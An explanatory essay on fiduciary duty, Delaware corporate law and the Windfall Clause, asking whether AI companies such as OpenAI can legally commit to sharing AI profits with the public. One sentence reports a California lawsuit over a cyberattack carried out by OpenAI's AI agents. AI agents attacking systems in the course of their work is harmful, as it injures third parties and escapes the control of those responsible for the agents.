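# Fiduciary duty and sharing the gains of AI: whether a company can legally bind itself to benefit the public

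## What fiduciary duty is, and why a promise of future gains is hard to keep

The OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018, says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's interests, or for a set purpose, rather than for one's own interests. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares this sentence with the aims of two rivals. Google DeepMind wants to build AI "to benefit humanity", and Anthropic commits to developing it "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Only OpenAI used the legal term, but Anthropic's phrase has a firmer legal footing because it is in the document that created the company.

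For OpenAI's sentence to be true in law, specific people would have to owe the duty under a document that binds them, and someone would need the right to sue if they broke it. Even then, it would be unclear what the duty requires. A company with such a duty would not necessarily have to share the wealth it gains from AI with humanity, partly because of the law and partly because of the Charter's wording.

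### The legal terms

A fiduciary duty requires a person, the fiduciary, to act for the sake of a beneficiary, which may be a person, a group or a purpose. The usual pairs in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) include lawyer and client, doctor and patient, and company director and shareholder.

A shareholder owns part of a company, so someone with 100 of its 1,000 shares owns a tenth of it. Directors sit on the board and have the final say over how the company runs, including hiring and dismissing the chief executive. The corporate charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is filed with a state to create the company and set its purpose and basic rules. Under OpenAI's 2015 corporate charter, the organization was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a statement on a website, not a corporate charter.

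OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe and to whom. *The Delaware Way*, published by the State of Delaware, divides a director's duty into care and loyalty. Care means making informed decisions, so directors who approve a merger without looking at the price breach it. Delaware courts intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Loyalty means putting the company and its shareholders ahead of oneself, so a director who has the company buy his own land at twice its value breaches it.

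*Meinhard v. Salmon*, a 1928 New York case, shows how strict the duty of loyalty can be. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) contrasts it with OpenAI's statement that it owes a duty to humanity. Meinhard and Salmon pooled their money to lease and develop a property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty because he should have told his partner about the offer and given him a chance to join in. The court could apply such a strict standard because the case involved one beneficiary and a plain question of fact. A duty to humanity covers people whose interests conflict. If an AI system reads X-rays for pennies, patients gain but radiologists lose their living, and a duty to all of them does not settle whose interest the directors should put first. Latsonas finds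 it hard to see how so broad a duty can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all."

Courts also give directors wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess decisions that are informed, made in good faith and free of conflicts of interest. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* describes a well-known case in which a New York court cleared the board of American Express, although the directors had passed up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money for no convincing gain. This matters for a promise to the public because the rule protects both a board that gives money away for a plausible business reason and a board that looks at the same facts and gives nothing.

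Finally, standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. A stranger who owned no shares in American Express could not have sued its board over the tax benefit, however foolish the decision. The people a charity exists to help usually cannot sue it either, and, as Latsonas explains, suing charities falls mostly to state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI on behalf of the people of California over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. That suit rests on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, so it will not test whether OpenAI owes humanity a fiduciary duty.

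### Whom the managers serve

An organization's legal form largely determines whom it must benefit. Latsonas illustrates this with a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a threatened library. She may deduct her costs, but everything else must go to the library. A nonprofit's managers are in the same position. They have no owners to pay and serve the charitable purpose, which is the public purpose to which the law ties the nonprofit's assets. If investors instead fund the same trip on the understanding that they keep whatever is left over, the friend sells media rights and builds an audience for their benefit. She is then like the manager of an ordinary corporation, whose directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders.

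In a trust, the trustee holds legal title to the money but must spend it as the trust's terms direct. If a grandmother gives a trustee $100,000 to pay for her grandson's schooling, the grandson can sue if the trustee doesn't follow those terms. A trust can also serve a purpose, such as relieving poverty. It then has no individual beneficiary like the grandson, so the attorney general usually enforces it.

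Delaware also offers a hybrid, the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company, and a public benefit named in its charter. In the cycling story, the friend has now made promises to both the library and the investors, and each dollar can go to only one of them. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires.

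OpenAI today consists of a nonprofit that controls a PBC, and the answer to the opening question differs between them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is one of the restructuring agreements, the undertakings OpenAI gave to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Under it, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The mission, stated in the nonprofit's corporate charter, is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI uses AGI to mean autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. So something close to the 2018 sentence is true for the nonprofit's board. The PBC's directors run the business that would earn the profits. They must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, but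 on everything else, including what to do with the money, they balance it against other interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, had objected in May 2025 that the PBC's directors would have no "primary fiduciary duty" to put the charitable mission first.

It is unclear what legal force the 2018 Charter has in the current arrangement. It once had contractual backing. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm, which gave the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." The 2025 memorandum obliges the PBC to publish the Charter, and describes it as the principles the PBC "will use to execute the Mission." Not For Private Gain (2026) reads this as a requirement to adopt those principles,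 but the wording also allows a company's lawyer to argue that the PBC only has to publish them.

### Profits, ownership and access

Even if the Charter did bind every director, nothing in the passage containing the fiduciary sentence would oblige the company to pay anyone. The sentence comes under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", and the text around it is mostly about how people use the technology. OpenAI commits there to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "to ensure it is used for the benefit of all", to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and to minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. The commitment on concentrated power is about uses of AI, so a court would have to stretch it to cover dividends, even though one could argue that a firm with trillions of dollars in profit is itself an undue concentration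 of power. OpenAI's earlier wording was more demanding because it also called for evenness, and a benefit can be broad but very uneven. Fortune (2026) found that the company's filings for 2016 and 2017 used the phrase "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

A company that wants to share the gains of AI has at least three different things it could share.

- **Profits** are what remains after costs. A company that earns $10 billion and pays $1 billion of it into a public fund shares its profits.
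- **Ownership** means shares in the company itself. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, held a stake worth about $130 billion when Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced the new structure as chair of the board. The New York Times put the Foundation's wealth at $167 billion in December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A company can share ownership before it has earned anything, and the value can fall as well as rise.
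- **Access** means use of the products, free or at a price people can afford. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated one version in February 2025, when he wrote of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power to run AI with, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported.

Clare, Manning and Dennis classify the benefits slightly differently in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They group profits and shareholdings together as financial proceeds, and they add the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power and training, which matter to countries that want their own AI industry.

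A company can benefit humanity without sharing its gains. Suppose a hypothetical company sells an AI doctor for a dollar a month to two billion people, most of whom have never had a doctor. Each subscription costs the company 50 cents a month to provide, so it makes $12 billion a year, all of which goes to shareholders. Its directors could truthfully say that they have benefited humanity, perhaps more than any charity in history. A duty to "benefit humanity" gives nobody grounds to complain that the company has shared no profits or ownership with the public.

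OpenAI's recent statements lean toward this reading. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects widely shared prosperity to come from putting easy-to-use AI with a lot of computing power "into the hands of everyone", and from making AI infrastructure much cheaper. He writes that governments may need to consider new economic models. His principles do not include the fiduciary sentence. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that everyone should have an opportunity for "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", but what they offer is a "personal AGI" for each person on Earth. The Decoder observed that the April principles' focus on access lets OpenAI present itself as spreading power while it remains a central provider.

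The case for access is better than that remark suggests. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with rural electrification, and farm families did gain far more from light and refrigeration than they would have from a small dividend from the power company. But access cannot replace a wage. A radiologist who has lost her job to a cheap AI system gets little comfort from its low price. Clare and colleagues also point out that prices for advanced models are falling quickly and that companies already have commercial reasons to reach new users, so a company could keep a promise of access by doing what it would have done without it.

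The commercial incentive, however, is against sharing profits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which firms automate, workers lose income, and every firm then sells less because its customers are poorer. Firms in the model still don't share profits with workers, because each would recover only part of what it gave away. If workers spend a fraction λ of each dollar they receive on the industry's products, and the industry has N firms of equal size, the firm that gave the dollar gets back λ/N. With ten firms, and workers who spend 60 cents of each dollar in the industry, it gets back six cents. Even in the most favorable case, with two firms and workers who spend everything in the industry, it gets back only 50 cents. The model leaves out reputation, conscience and fear of regulation, any of which might lead a real company to share its profits. But if the public wants a share,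 it probably needs to get an explicit commitment.

### Why the promise gets harder to keep

The time to get that commitment is early, while the profits are distant and nobody knows who will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a contract by which an AI company promises in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. In its example, a company signs in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of making $5 trillion a year by 2060. If that happens, it owes $488 billion every year from then on. Money due in four decades is worth little today, so the paper discounts the payments at 10 percent a year, roughly the return that investors in internet software expect, and then multiplies by the 1 percent chance. The expected cost at signing is about $649 million, which is in the range of what the most generous corporate donors already gave in a year. Compounding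 10 percent strictly over 41 years gives something closer to $1 billion, but this doesn't change the argument.

Later, when the windfall is ten years away and the odds are one in two, the same arithmetic gives an expected cost of more than $900 billion, though the company has still not earned a dollar of the windfall. The pressure to drop the promise therefore begins before the profits arrive, once investors are willing to pay for the prospect of them. AI companies reach that point early because they need so much capital. By the figures Lévesque cites, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, yet investors value it very highly. OpenAI dropped its limit on what investors could earn in 2025, while it was still losing money.

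By then the people with a say have also changed. Newer shareholders bought at a price that assumed they would keep the profits, and employees hold stock too. The directors may not be the ones who made the promise, and under the business judgment rule a court will seldom examine whether they were right to read the promise narrowly.

A company's leaders may also have honest reasons to revise a promise. An early promise is easy to make partly because it is vague, and it is vague because nobody yet knows what the technology or the business will look like. Altman conceded in 2025, in a letter that Frazier quotes, that OpenAI's founders had no "detailed sense" of how they would accomplish their mission. In his 2026 principles, he expressed a readiness to change position as the company learns more and pledged to be open about when and why. That is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but outsiders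 have great difficulty telling whether new facts or financial interest led to a change, and the company's leaders may not always be able to tell either.

Whether the law can hold a company to its promise depends on four questions. First, may the company promise the money at all, when its directors owe duties to shareholders who would rather keep it? Second, is the promise binding, as a contract or a clause in a corporate charter can be, or is it a statement of hopes? Third, who has standing to enforce it, given that humanity cannot sue? Fourth, who can undo it? If the board and the shareholders can repeal the commitment by a vote, it is weakest when the profits arrive, because that is when shareholders have the most to gain from repealing it.

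## How much an ordinary company may give away

One argument that directors may not give a company's profits to the public starts from shareholder primacy, the view that directors must run the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Latsonas, for example, writes that a traditional for-profit corporation has a "single aim", to maximize its stockholders' profits. A gift leaves shareholders with less money, so on this view directors who make a large gift breach their duty.

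Delaware's courts expect directors to serve shareholders, but they readily accept that a gift can earn back its cost in goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues reviewed the handful of modern lawsuits over corporate philanthropy and found none in which an American court had struck down a gift. But the larger of the two gifts in the leading Delaware cases cost roughly $90 million, so those cases are a weak guide to how courts would rule if an AI company gave away tens of billions.

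### Whether directors must serve shareholders

The classic case is *Dodge v. Ford*. In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, announced that it would stop paying special dividends, although it had just earned about $60 million in a year and held about $54 million in cash and bonds. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. Ford's testimony left the judges with the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. He could have testified that cheaper cars would sell in greater numbers and make everyone richer.

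In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and ordered Ford to pay a special dividend of about $19 million. People who cite the case for shareholder primacy tend to leave out that the court refused to stop Ford's new plant, on the ground that judges are not business experts. The court also left alone Ford's price cut, the policy that did most for the public.

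*Dodge* is a century-old Michigan case. The nearest Delaware equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark*, from 2010. Craigslist ran classified advertisements, most of them free, and eBay had bought 28 percent of it. After eBay launched a competing site, craigslist's two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the holding of anyone who bought a large block of shares. This limited eBay's choice of buyers for its stake. The two men said the plan would preserve craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler struck it down. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders", and he would not uphold a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" aimed at something else. But he did not make craigslist charge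 for its advertisements, and eBay had not asked him to.

The duty is strictest when a company is up for sale. In *Revlon* (1986), the board favored one bidder over another partly because that bidder promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued to some of its investors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors may ordinarily consider other groups' interests if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders", but must seek the best price once they are selling control of the company. So the board of an ordinary AI company could not accept $900 billion in cash from a buyer who promised to fund public health if another buyer offered $1 trillion without such a promise.

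Shareholder primacy is therefore a fair description of Delaware law, in the sense that directors of an ordinary company may help other people as a way to benefit shareholders, but not purely for its own sake. In practice this constrains directors less than it seems to, because courts let them decide how long to wait for the benefit, and almost any act of generosity might benefit shareholders over thirty years. Open Casebook's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* explains that the board alone determines what counts as the long term, and that a longer horizon gives it more discretion.

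### What shareholders get from a gift

Many lawyers once doubted that a company had the power to make gifts at all, whether or not they cost shareholders money. *A.P. Smith v. Barlow* (1953) did much to settle the question. A New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants gave $1,500 to Princeton University, and some shareholders objected. The company's president testified that the gift would create goodwill and help to supply educated employees. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the gift and reasoned more broadly that private business depends on a healthy society, which universities help to sustain. The company did not have to show that the gift would lead to any sales.

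Section 122(9) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows every corporation to make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". It sets no maximum and does not mention any benefit to shareholders. But as O'Keefe and colleagues note, directors must still use the power to donate in the company's interests. The same duty limits their use of other corporate powers. A company may borrow money, for example, but its directors would breach their duty if they borrowed a billion dollars to please a friend at the bank.

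*Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969) set a limit on corporate gifts. Girard Henderson controlled the company Alexander Dawson, in which his ex-wife held a large block of shares. According to Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, he asked the board to give $528,000 of stock to the company's charitable foundation to pay for a camp for underprivileged boys. He met resistance and got the gift through only after removing five directors. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, upheld the gift. It read section 122(9) as authorizing any *reasonable* gift and took the federal tax deduction as a guide to what is reasonable. The gift was 2.8 percent of the company's $19.1 million income that year. LexPlug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson* notes that a corporation could then deduct gifts of up to 5 percent.

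The court reasoned that the shareholders benefited because giving to people in need helps to justify large private fortunes, and so protects the people who hold them. If that counts as a benefit, AI companies have a better case than Alexander Dawson did. Its shareholders were in no danger of losing their fortunes if the company didn't fund a boys' camp. But a company that puts millions of people out of work has good reason to fear new taxes, strict regulation or a forced break-up, and its directors could sensibly conclude that sharing some of the money is cheaper.

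### Where the protection stops

Courts never look closely at most corporate gifts, because under the business judgment rule a shareholder who objects must show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or acting in bad faith. Showing that the directors chose a charity they like is not enough. But a director who draws a salary from the charity would probably lose the rule's protection.

Even where the rule applies, the shareholder can still allege waste. In an ordinary transaction, waste means an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would think the company had received fair value. A gift is one-sided on purpose, so Delaware courts ask instead whether it was reasonable. A majority of shareholders can forgive many of a board's failings, but Delaware law has traditionally required a unanimous vote to approve waste, so one dissenter could still challenge an enormous gift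 even if 99 percent of the shareholders supported it.

In *Kahn v. Sullivan*, Holland (1991) applied these rules for the Delaware Supreme Court to a gift that looked very much like a favor to the boss. Armand Hammer, the chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, had an art collection worth $300 million to $400 million. When he fell out with the Los Angeles museum that had expected to receive it, Occidental agreed to build him a museum, named after him, next to its headquarters. The company would spend about $50 million on construction and at least $35 million on an annuity to cover running costs, and it would charge no rent for 30 years. Occidental had earned $574 million before tax in 1988.

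Shareholders sued, and some soon agreed to a settlement that capped the construction costs, put Occidental's name on the building, and limited the company's later gifts to Hammer's charities to about three cents a share, or nearly $9 million a year. Other shareholders, including California's public pension fund, called this inadequate. The Court of Chancery called the settlement "meager" and doubted the claim that having Occidental's name on the building was worth $10 million, but it approved the settlement because it thought the shareholders would probably lose at trial. Eight outside directors had considered the gift with the help of a 96-page legal memorandum, and had later hired independent lawyers. The judge also accepted that the company would gain some goodwill. On the claim of waste, he found the gift within the range of reasonableness, given Occidental's net worth, its income and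 the tax benefits.

The Supreme Court affirmed, and endorsed both the reasonableness test and the use of the tax code as a guide. But both courts decided only that a settlement was acceptable because the claims behind it were weak, not whether the gift was lawful. They also left open how large the gift was. O'Keefe and colleagues report that one side valued it at 7 percent of Occidental's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. If the higher figure is right, a company may sometimes give well above the tax ceiling, but basing a corporate policy on that would be rash.

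### A company with $100 billion in profit

The tax ceiling has risen since *Theodora*. A corporation can now deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income and carry any excess forward for five years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 added a floor, so for tax years that begin after December 31, 2025, a corporation can deduct only the part of its giving above 1 percent of its taxable income.

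Take an ordinary Delaware company with $100 billion in profit, all of it taxable, and directors who offer some business reason for their generosity.

If the company gives 0.1 percent of its income, or $100 million, it can deduct nothing, because the gift is below the $1 billion floor. The gift is still very safe from legal challenge, because it is a much smaller share of income than the gift to the boys' camp was. A court would probably dismiss a lawsuit before trial. The new floor should not count against the gift, because the *Theodora* court was looking for the point at which Congress thought giving became excessive, and only the ceiling indicates that.

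A gift of 10 percent, or $10 billion, is exactly at the ceiling. The company can deduct $9 billion of it, which saves $1.9 billion in federal tax at the 21 percent rate. A court would probably uphold the gift if independent directors had studied it properly, but this is less certain than you might expect from the percentage, because goodwill does not grow in proportion to the money spent on it. Occidental got a museum next door where it could entertain clients, and a $10 billion gift has to bring a benefit a hundred times as large. The directors would be wise to have evidence of that benefit, such as an analysis of what hostile legislation would cost the company.

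A gift of 50 percent, or $50 billion, is five times the benchmark, and the deduction for the year is still only $9 billion. A court would probably find the gift unreasonable unless the directors could point to a concrete return, such as a deal with the government that spared the company a larger tax. Their best argument would be to compare the gift with the company's value instead of its profit. If investors value the company at 30 times its profit, it is worth $3 trillion, and $50 billion is less than 2 percent of that. The judge in the Occidental case did consider net worth as well as income. But this argument could only justify a single gift, because a company that gives up half its profit every year takes away roughly half the value of its shareholders' stock.

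The directors are in a much weaker position if they openly deny that shareholders will benefit. The business judgment rule presumes that directors honestly believe their decision is good for the company, and directors who disclaim that belief undercut the presumption themselves. Delaware courts treat deliberately acting for some purpose other than the company's interests as bad faith. The directors could also have to pay damages personally, because a corporate charter can excuse them from damages for carelessness but not for bad faith. The $50 billion gift would almost certainly fail in court, and the $10 billion gift probably would too.

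The law is less clear on the $100 million gift. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, says in its *Principles of Corporate Governance* that a company may devote a reasonable amount to philanthropy even if this does not increase its profit. *eBay* supports the opposite view. The small gift would probably survive, if only because few shareholders would bother to contest a thousandth of a year's profit.

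The directors of an ordinary company would be unwise to declare, as OpenAI's Charter does, that their "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Shareholders who sued over a gift would quote it. Directors are safer in court if they describe generosity as self-interest. This is bad for the public, because directors who give for the good of the business have a reason to stop as soon as giving no longer helps it.

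### Binding the next board

Even a board that wants to keep giving may not last, since shareholders who dislike its generosity can elect different directors. To make the gifts continue, the current board has to bind future boards, and section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute restricts how it can do so. That section requires a company's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", except as the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Courts have long read it as a limit on agreements that substantially take away the directors' freedom to use their own judgment in managing the company.

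*Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998) applied the rule. Quickturn, a technology company, faced a hostile bidder who planned to replace its directors. The old board adopted a provision that would have barred a newly elected board, for six months, from removing the company's poison pill to let that bidder buy the company. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the provision down because it took an important power from the new directors and Quickturn's charter didn't authorize that.

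Companies nonetheless often bind their future boards. A 20-year lease outlasts most of the directors who sign it. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court observed that a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles, but has not given up its authority for that reason alone. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster later distinguished contracts with outsiders, which exercise the company's power, from contracts that are really internal restrictions on the board. A promise to pay a charity a tenth of all profits above some threshold looks more like the lease, because later directors would still run the business as they saw fit and then pay the charity its share. If the charity could also veto the annual budget or the choice of chief executive, the promise would look more like an internal restriction.

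The recent dispute over this line concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. Before selling shares to the public, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The board needed his prior approval for eighteen kinds of decision, including borrowing more than $20 million, paying most dividends, adopting the annual budget and changing the company's name. A pension fund that owned shares sued nine years later. In February 2024 Laster held that many of the agreement's provisions violated section 141(a) and were void, meaning they had never had legal effect.

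Many companies had similar agreements, so business lawyers were alarmed, and Delaware's legislature acted within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 1, 2024, lets a company make contracts with its current or prospective stockholders that restrict what it may do, require someone's approval before it acts, or commit it to certain actions. The company can do this "notwithstanding" section 141(a), but it cannot agree to anything that its charter forbids or that Delaware law would not allow in a charter. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) explains that the amendment also covers older agreements, except those already in litigation when it took effect.

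The Moelis case was one of those exceptions, so the appeal went ahead, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain the reasoning in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The company could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable, which means valid until somebody successfully challenges it. The pension fund had waited too long to challenge it. The court did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a), so that question remains open for any agreement that section 122(18) does not cover.

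The reversal could matter a great deal for a promise to share profits, because such a promise might require no payment for decades. Shareholders normally have about three years from the time of the agreement to bring this kind of challenge. If a company signs and publishes its promise in 2027 and owes nothing until 2045, a shareholder who first objects in 2045 is probably too late to challenge the agreement as an improper restriction on the board. But Gibson Dunn notes that shareholders may still challenge how an agreement operates in particular circumstances.

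Section 122(18) covers only contracts with stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, so a charity that owns no shares has to rely on the older law. The company could give the charity shares, and the OpenAI Foundation, for example, already holds a large stake in OpenAI's business. But no court seems to have decided whether a charity that owns shares receives a promise to donate profits *as a stockholder*.

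Any such agreement also needs careful drafting. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, Laster (2026) approved a settlement over another founders' agreement. The settlement added a "fiduciary out", a clause that lets the board act without the founders' approval if it reasonably decides that its duties require this. The clause protects ordinary shareholders from founders who try to keep control, but in a promise to share profits it would give the company a way to stop paying. Directors would be most likely to decide that their duties required this when the payments became large.

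Section 122(18) also does not release directors from their own duties when they sign. They must still believe that the promise is good for the company, which is easier while the payments are distant and unlikely. This is the reasoning behind the Windfall Clause.

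## A contract to give away extreme profits: the Windfall Clause

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI far more capable than people should serve all of humanity, and he suggested that a profit-making company could commit itself to this by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would receive the profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would be divided evenly among all people. Bostrom thought the clause would cost a company almost nothing to adopt, because managers and investors don't plan around profits that are so unlikely.

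O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI developed the suggestion in a 2020 report. They proposed a formula for the payments and argued that American directors can legally sign such a clause. OpenAI helped fund the report. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said the team had pitched the idea informally at a few places and the reactions were generally positive. No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause since.

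### What a company would owe

The contract is between an AI company, called the signatory, and a distributor, an organization that would receive the payments and spend them for the public.

The payment depends on the signatory's profit for the year, before income tax, as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues use a share because a fixed sum could go out of date. If AI makes the world ten times richer, a profit of a trillion dollars may be unremarkable. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. If world output is $110 trillion and a signatory makes $2 trillion, it owes about $190 billion:

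| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $110 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $990 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $900 billion | $180 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2 trillion | $189.9 billion |

That is 9.5 percent of the company's profit. In general, a company whose profit P is between 1 and 10 percent of world output W owes 0.00009W + 0.2(P − 0.01W). The first term is the full payment for the 1 percent bracket, and the second is a fifth of the profit above that bracket.

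The company keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it still has a reason to earn more. Under Bostrom's version, with a ceiling of a trillion dollars, the same company would hand over $1 trillion and gain nothing from doubling its profit. The 1 percent bracket raises little money, and a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away roughly that share. The bracket is mainly useful as practice, because the distributor can set up its systems while little is at stake. A company that has made small payments for years will also struggle to argue that it never meant the promise to be binding.

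Shared equally, $190 billion comes to about $23 a year for each person on Earth. The same money would give the poorest billion people $190 each, so the choice of recipients matters a great deal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that choice open, but they doubt that the distributor should hand out only cash. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. *The Windfall Trust*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes one possible recipient: a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share and which would pay the most vulnerable people first. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate organization.

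### Why directors could sign

Delaware's courts expect a corporate gift to be reasonable in size, and $190 billion a year seems very unlikely to meet that standard. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge directors by what they knew when they signed the clause. In their 2019 example, the expected cost at signing was only about $649 million.

"The Windfall Clause" compares its proposal with stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price the company sets today. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. By 2013 he had made more than $5.3 billion from them, before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them. The comparison works well on timing but less well on what the company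 gets in return. Options pay for work and give the employee a reason to raise the share price, while a Windfall Clause brings only goodwill.

Goodwill can be valuable, though. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38 percent lower than companies with a poor one. Other differences between the companies may explain much of the gap, but even a small part of that saving would help an AI company that competes for very expensive researchers. Governments may also treat a signatory more gently. An odd precedent comes from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check in 1946 for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money.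 The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

A company starts to gain goodwill when it signs the Windfall Clause, but it makes the payments decades later, if at all, so directors can defend the exchange even if the benefits and costs are nominally equal.

The brackets also keep the payments closer to ordinary philanthropy as a share of profit than in dollars. Under the illustrative rates, the payment stays below 10 percent of profit, the tax ceiling that Delaware's courts use as a guide, until profit reaches about 1.9 percent of world output, or $2.1 trillion. A company that makes $2 trillion in profit would therefore be just within the guideline even if the court ignored expected cost. No court has applied the guideline to a payment near this size, so it gives directors some reassurance but not a safe harbor.

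A shareholder might instead sue when the first large payment falls due. O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether directors could lawfully make the promise and then breach their duties by keeping it. They reject this because companies regularly have to honor deals that turned out badly. Courts are also reluctant to take contractual rights away from an innocent party. In the *El Paso* litigation of 2012, the Delaware Court of Chancery thought shareholders who objected to a merger would probably win, but it refused to rewrite the deal at the buyer's expense. In *Revlon*, the court blocked a bidder's contractual rights, but that bidder had helped shut out a rival. A distributor is therefore safest if it has no ties to the directors who sign.

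### Whether a windfall is still improbable

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, their brackets would have required almost no company to pay. In 2018 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profit exceeded 0.1 percent of world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made about 0.06 percent.

The directors of NVIDIA, whose chips run much of the world's AI, could hardly describe a windfall as a 1 percent chance four decades away. The company reported net income of $125 billion for the two quarters that ended in October 2026. That is already more than 0.1 percent of $110 trillion, and the Clause counts profit before tax, which is higher. In the latest quarter NVIDIA's operating income was $77.5 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Four such quarters would come to $310 billion, on which a signatory would owe about $2 billion. The 20 percent rate starts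 at $1.1 trillion, about three and a half times as much. If operating income kept growing at the same pace, NVIDIA would reach that level in less than two years. That is unlikely, because its customers would have to keep raising their spending on chips just as fast.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is close enough to the 0.1 percent line that the definition of profit could decide which side it falls on. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), the company had operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter but net income of $26.47 billion, largely because shares it holds in other companies had lost value. Four such quarters would produce $162 billion in operating income, above the line, but $106 billion in net income, below it. Income before tax is probably between the two.

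A profitable company may also have no cash to spare. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the same quarter and its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. This hardly matters at the 1 percent rate, because Alphabet would owe at most around half a billion dollars a year. But a company in the 20 percent bracket that was still building data centers at that pace might have to borrow to pay the distributor.

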